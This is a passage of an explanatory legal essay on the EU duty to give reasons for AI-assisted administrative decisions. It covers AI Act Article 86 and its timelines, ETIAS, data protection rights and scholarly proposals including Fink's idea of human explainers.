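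The Act's wording suggests that somebody whom an authority refuses entry today cannot use Article 86. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that make it so do not yet apply. Under Article 111(2), the Act also covers operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date, which include every such system in use today, only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A court could still take the opposite view, since the legislature did not postpone Article 86 itself and a deployer does not need technical standards to say what role its software played. For older systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must in any case comply by 2 August 2030.

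The Court of Justice has received questions about Article 86, but none in a case involving a public authority. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case in which a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that the automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86, and the Sofia court has asked 17 questions. Annex III does not list billing among its uses. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) identified a second reference that invokes Article 86 and wrote in May that neither reference could succeed on that basis yet.

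The AI Act sets a separate timetable for AI in large border databases. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text of Article 111(1), under which AI components of the systems in Annex X do not have to comply with the Act until 31 December 2030 if they are on the market or in service before 2 August 2027. These systems include ETIAS and the Schengen Information System, a database of alerts on people and objects.

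ETIAS has not started. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely, and in October Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) said a start in 2026 was unlikely. If its AI components enter service before August 2027, travellers may have to wait until the end of 2030 for the Act's protection. Components first supplied after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 would have to comply from the start, so a longer delay could leave travellers better protected. Until the Act applies, they have the duty to give reasons and data protection law.

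| | Charter duty (Article 41) | EUDPR (Articles 15–17 and 24) | AI Act (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An EU body takes a decision, with or without AI | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects; after *SCHUFA*, possibly a score on which an official draws strongly | Decision with such effects, based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, which the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
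| **Content** | The facts and law behind the decision, clear enough to allow a challenge and court review | The logic involved; after *Dun & Bradstreet*, the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| **Gaps** | Unclear how far the authority must explain the AI system | No help for companies or without personal data; many decisions by officials fall outside; access only on request | Few uses of AI covered; no clear duty to explain how the system reached its output; probably unusable before December 2027, and later for many existing systems |

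## How have other scholars responded, and how has Fink developed the argument?

Several other scholars have asked what the duty to give reasons requires when an authority uses AI, but most do not refer to *Reasoned A(I)dministration*. The Bristol law professor Sanchez-Graells is an exception. In *Resh(AI)ping good administration*, he lists the article among several works behind what he calls an "emerging consensus" that the current legal framework deals badly with some or most of the risks of automated decisions, but he does not discuss what Fink and Finck say about reasons. He also wrote for an online symposium on good administration and AI that Fink edited with Simona Demková and Giulia Gentile.

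The other scholars seem to have reached their answers independently of Fink and Finck. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt, for example, cite Sanchez-Graells but not Fink and Finck.

### Errors that affect many people at once

Sanchez-Graells objects that individual rights mostly take effect only after an authority has made a decision about someone. By then the authority has already chosen its data and model, and those choices largely determine what happens to everyone the system assesses. An official who misunderstands the law can decide only so many cases before someone wins a challenge, but software can repeat the same mistake in far more. His examples include Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients, and the British Post Office's faulty Horizon software. A wrong result can also spread between authorities that share data, when one treats another's suspicion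 of benefit fraud as grounds for its own investigation.

He proposes two remedies. First, an independent body would have to license a system before an authority could use it. He would not let authorities assess themselves, because they and their suppliers have reasons to play down problems. People would gain a right not to be affected by decisions from unlicensed systems, and an authority that ignored this right could have its decisions declared void and have to pay compensation. Second, he proposes a duty of automated redress. An authority that learned of possible harm would have to suspend the system, put things right for everyone affected without waiting for claims, and report the problem to the licensing body. He would prefer to amend the Charter for this, since he doubts courts could stretch the existing rights so far.

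His argument supports Fink and Finck's finding that the law has gaps, but he thinks the most serious one lies elsewhere. Suppose a border authority gives every refused traveller excellent reasons, while a fault in its data produces thousands of wrong "security risk" labels. Each traveller would still have to complain separately, and many would not. But good statements of reasons would help people notice the fault, which has to happen before any redress can begin. A lawyer could see, for example, that forty refusals relied on the same out-of-date database. The proposal also leaves open how much evidence an authority needs before it must switch off a system, so a single mistaken complaint might be enough to stop one that works well.

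### Is the standard for human officials enough?

A group of legal scholars who start from Danish law think that authorities need no new rules on explanation. Their example is a Danish law under which municipalities compensate parents who lose earnings while caring at home for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". A municipality that refuses has to say what illness the child has, what counts as serious, and why this illness does not. Nobody expects an account of the caseworker's brain activity, and the group sees no more need for an account of an algorithm's calculations, because neither would connect the facts to the law. The group compared Denmark, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, EU law and European human rights law, and found that none requires full technical transparency.

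To maintain the standard in practice, they suggest an "administrative Turing test", after Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence. A person and an algorithm each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official, not knowing which draft is which, bases the final decision on the more convincing one. The result then becomes training data for the algorithm. In another version, the authority splits its cases at random between human drafters and the algorithm. Both arrangements keep people writing decisions from scratch, so the algorithm does not go on repeating old practice after, say, doctors start to diagnose an illness differently.

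Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), make the same distinction between causes and justifications but draw the opposite conclusion. Because brain processes are irrelevant to the law, they argue, our failure to understand them doesn't excuse an opaque algorithm. The law requires officials to give their "motivating reasons", the facts that they believed justified the decision and on which they acted. Someone who turns down cake because she is lactose intolerant and thinks it contains milk has a motivating reason. Even if she is wrong about the milk, she can state her reason and somebody can correct her. An inscrutable algorithm produces a prediction without a reason that anyone could correct.

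People also give false reasons, sometimes without knowing it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that courts can deal with this because judges and lawyers think much as officials do. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), for instance, the US Supreme Court examined the Secretary of Commerce's actual reasons for putting a citizenship question back into the census.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi also do not think an authority can make up for an unexplained prediction by describing how developers built and tested the system. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit. When asked why, she explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she avoids bias. All of this may be true and even reassuring, but the applicant still does not know why she refused. They argue that such an answer fails to respect the applicant as a person capable of understanding reasons. They call this a "normative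 cost" and accept that greater accuracy or speed will often justify it. They do not apply the argument to systems whose results a person can check independently, such as facial recognition software that matches a photograph.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi also expect the harm to accumulate. The sociologist Max Weber called the modern world "disenchanted" because people believe they could find out how the forces governing their lives work, even if they never try. If enough public bodies relied on inscrutable predictions, people could no longer believe this about their own government. Sarid and Ben-Zvi warn of this danger without predicting it, and admit that it is hard to say how widely such systems would have to be used before it arose.

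Much of the disagreement depends on what the AI contributes to the decision. In the Danish example, everyone may agree on the child's diagnosis and disagree only about whether it is serious enough. An official can judge a draft on that question by reading it. The "security risk" label is a prediction about a person, and the border officer may find nothing in the file that supports or refutes it. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt draw a similar line between systems that produce the facts for a decision and systems that interpret the law and apply it to the facts. The existing standard may well be enough if software only helps to apply the law and an official really reconsiders the case. Sarid and Ben-Zvi have the better argument when the software supplies the facts. Fink and Finck's conclusion also holds in those cases, because the duty to give reasons does not settle how an official should explain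 a fact that a model produced.

The Turing test would not solve this problem, because a senior official picks the draft they find more convincing, and an algorithm trained on past decisions may be very good at writing drafts that sound like them.

### What an authority would have to disclose

Galetta and Hofmann want reasons to be more complete when an authority has used AI than when it has not. They say the authority should disclose that it used an automated tool, which databases the tool drew on, and what kind of system it was. It should also identify the information behind the particular decision, say how the system processed it, and explain how the output influenced the result. They base this on the duty of care in EU law, which requires an authority to examine carefully all the information that might affect its decision. They therefore use existing principles to supply much of the content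 that Fink and Finck thought unclear. But they are proposing what "should be the new standard", and no judgment has yet adopted it.

Galetta and Hofmann emphasise data so strongly partly because of experience in France. Since 2016, a French code has given people a right to information about the algorithmic rules behind administrative decisions, including the criteria and their weights. They do not find the early results promising, because knowing how a system works in general may not help someone understand a decision in their own case. Access to the source code of a large language model would help even less. But an authority can record which database it searched and which entry produced a match, even if nobody can follow the model's calculations. It would have to tag data as they move between databases and keep records that reveal any tampering. Galetta and Hofmann would also let people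 who ask for their file see these data.

This would help the traveller a good deal if the label drew on a police record about a stolen passport, because the traveller would know which record to dispute. It would help less if the model combined fifty correct entries, because a log would list them without showing which ones determined the label. Galetta and Hofmann also want authorities to show how the data were weighted, which would require a model whose weighting somebody can explain.

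Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt try to predict what the Court of Justice will require. They think an explanation may have to cover at least the types of personal data used, the system's output, how the system functions, the assessment criteria, the decisive legal considerations, possible counterarguments and the available remedies. They compiled this list from the Court's judgments and criticise other scholars' longer lists for having no basis in the sources the Court usually relies on.

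The list's items on assessment criteria and data look doubtful, however. The Court said in *Ligue des droits humains* that authorities need not necessarily reveal the assessment criteria during the administrative procedure, so the list may go further than the judgment that inspired it. The list may also require too little detail about the data. A traveller who learns only that the system used "travel history" cannot do much with that, but one who learns that it used a 2019 visa refusal may be able to show that the refusal concerned someone else. Galetta and Hofmann's standard would require the more specific answer.

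Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt think it highly likely that the Court will let people see both the input and the output at the hearing before an adverse measure, if these form part of the factual basis for the decision. The traveller could then correct a mistake before the officer decides. If the officer still refused entry, the statement of reasons would have to deal with the main objections. There would be exceptions, for instance for confidential information.

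They are less sure about systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Because the Court cannot legislate, they wonder whether it could require the same transparency for systems that the legislature deliberately left out. That doubt seems overstated for the duty to give reasons, because this duty does not depend on the AI Act.

### Fink's case for human explanations

Since 2022, Fink has looked for a purpose of the duty to give reasons beyond helping people challenge decisions and courts review them. In a lecture in Liège, summarised in Leiden University's *Gateways for Humanity* (2023), she said that the duty protects people against human failings such as arbitrariness and bias, but can also bring human virtues such as compassion into the decision. She called it a "gateway" for communication between the state and its citizens, through which people can "feel seen". She argued that if empathy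 is missing, even accurate "robot explanations" will not provide it.

Fink made the choice more explicit in February 2025, according to Leiden University's *Do we need a right to a human explanation?* (2025). Whether a human has to give the explanation depends on its purpose. An "explainer algorithm" might be enough to let someone challenge a decision, but not to protect their dignity. The flaws that Bordt, Finck and their colleagues found in post-hoc explanations weaken the case for relying on an algorithm even for challenges. A traveller who wants to contest a decision may therefore need a human explanation too, or at least a model that a human can follow.

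At a summer school that Finck organised in Tübingen in May 2025, Fink suggested that the people who oversee high-risk systems under the AI Act could also serve as "human explainers" who connect the system with the people it affects (Leiden University's *Melanie Fink Presents on ‘The Right to Human Explanation’* (2025)). An advantage is that the authority needs these officials anyway. But an overseer who cannot tell why the system labelled someone a security risk can offer that person little more than sympathy. This could make the decision easier to accept without helping the person contest it, a problem Wasserman Rozen and her colleagues also found with machine explanations.

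Fink's work on oversight deals with part of this problem. In May 2026 she published a chapter on Article 14 of the AI Act, and she discussed the subject in a podcast that Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) describes. She thinks that people are not good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but that they can provide an "ear" for those affected. She also warns that authorities set officials up to fail when they make them responsible for decisions they lack the time and understanding to influence. In the chapter she judges oversight by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A human explainer would need at least the first two. A border officer who listens carefully but has no power to let the traveller in can do little to remedy the decision. The proposal belongs to a research project funded until 2028, so Fink may still work out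 what an explainer must know and be able to decide.

### Article 41 alongside newer legislation

In June 2025 Fink spoke at the office of the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about poor administration by EU bodies. The 2022 article had asked whether legislation fills the gaps in the duty to give reasons. As Leiden University's *Melanie Fink Presents on 'Good Administration in the Age of AI'* (2025) reports, she now argued that Article 41 of the Charter can also fill gaps in the legislation. It applies where the data protection rules and the AI Act do not, for example when the Commission uses software to investigate a company such as Elf Aquitaine. The newer laws contain more detailed requirements and also bind private companies, but Fink added that constitutional principles are harder for a legislature to change. The Digital Omnibus later postponed the main rules for high-risk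 systems but could not change the Charter.

This view is more hopeful than the article's conclusion, though it does not contradict it. Article 41 gives Elf Aquitaine a right to reasons, but the courts still have to decide how much those reasons must reveal about the software. They could use the more detailed legislation to decide this. On MediaLaws, Demková takes a similar view, reading Articles 41 and 86 together. In June 2025 Fink and Demková were developing these ideas in a joint article, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

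The European Ombudsman had by then finished an inquiry into the Commission's own use of AI. It opened on 15 March 2024 and ended on 6 December with a series of suggestions, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission’s use of AI* (2024). The inquiry covered three tools, for analysing public feedback, managing competition cases and handling complaints. In the most relevant suggestion, the Ombudsman stressed that every AI system supporting the Commission's decisions should enable the Commission to give reasons, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's news item *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability*. This matches Fink's view of Article 41, but the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

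A later European Ombudsman inquiry arose after a Polish company failed to win money from an EU innovation programme. The complaint alleged that outside experts had used AI tools to assess proposals (CADE's *European Ombudsman opens inquiry into AI use in EU funding evaluations*). On 30 October 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to keep better records of such use (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026)). Without those records, the Commission could not tell an applicant that AI played a part, which is the simplest of Galetta and Hofmann's demands.
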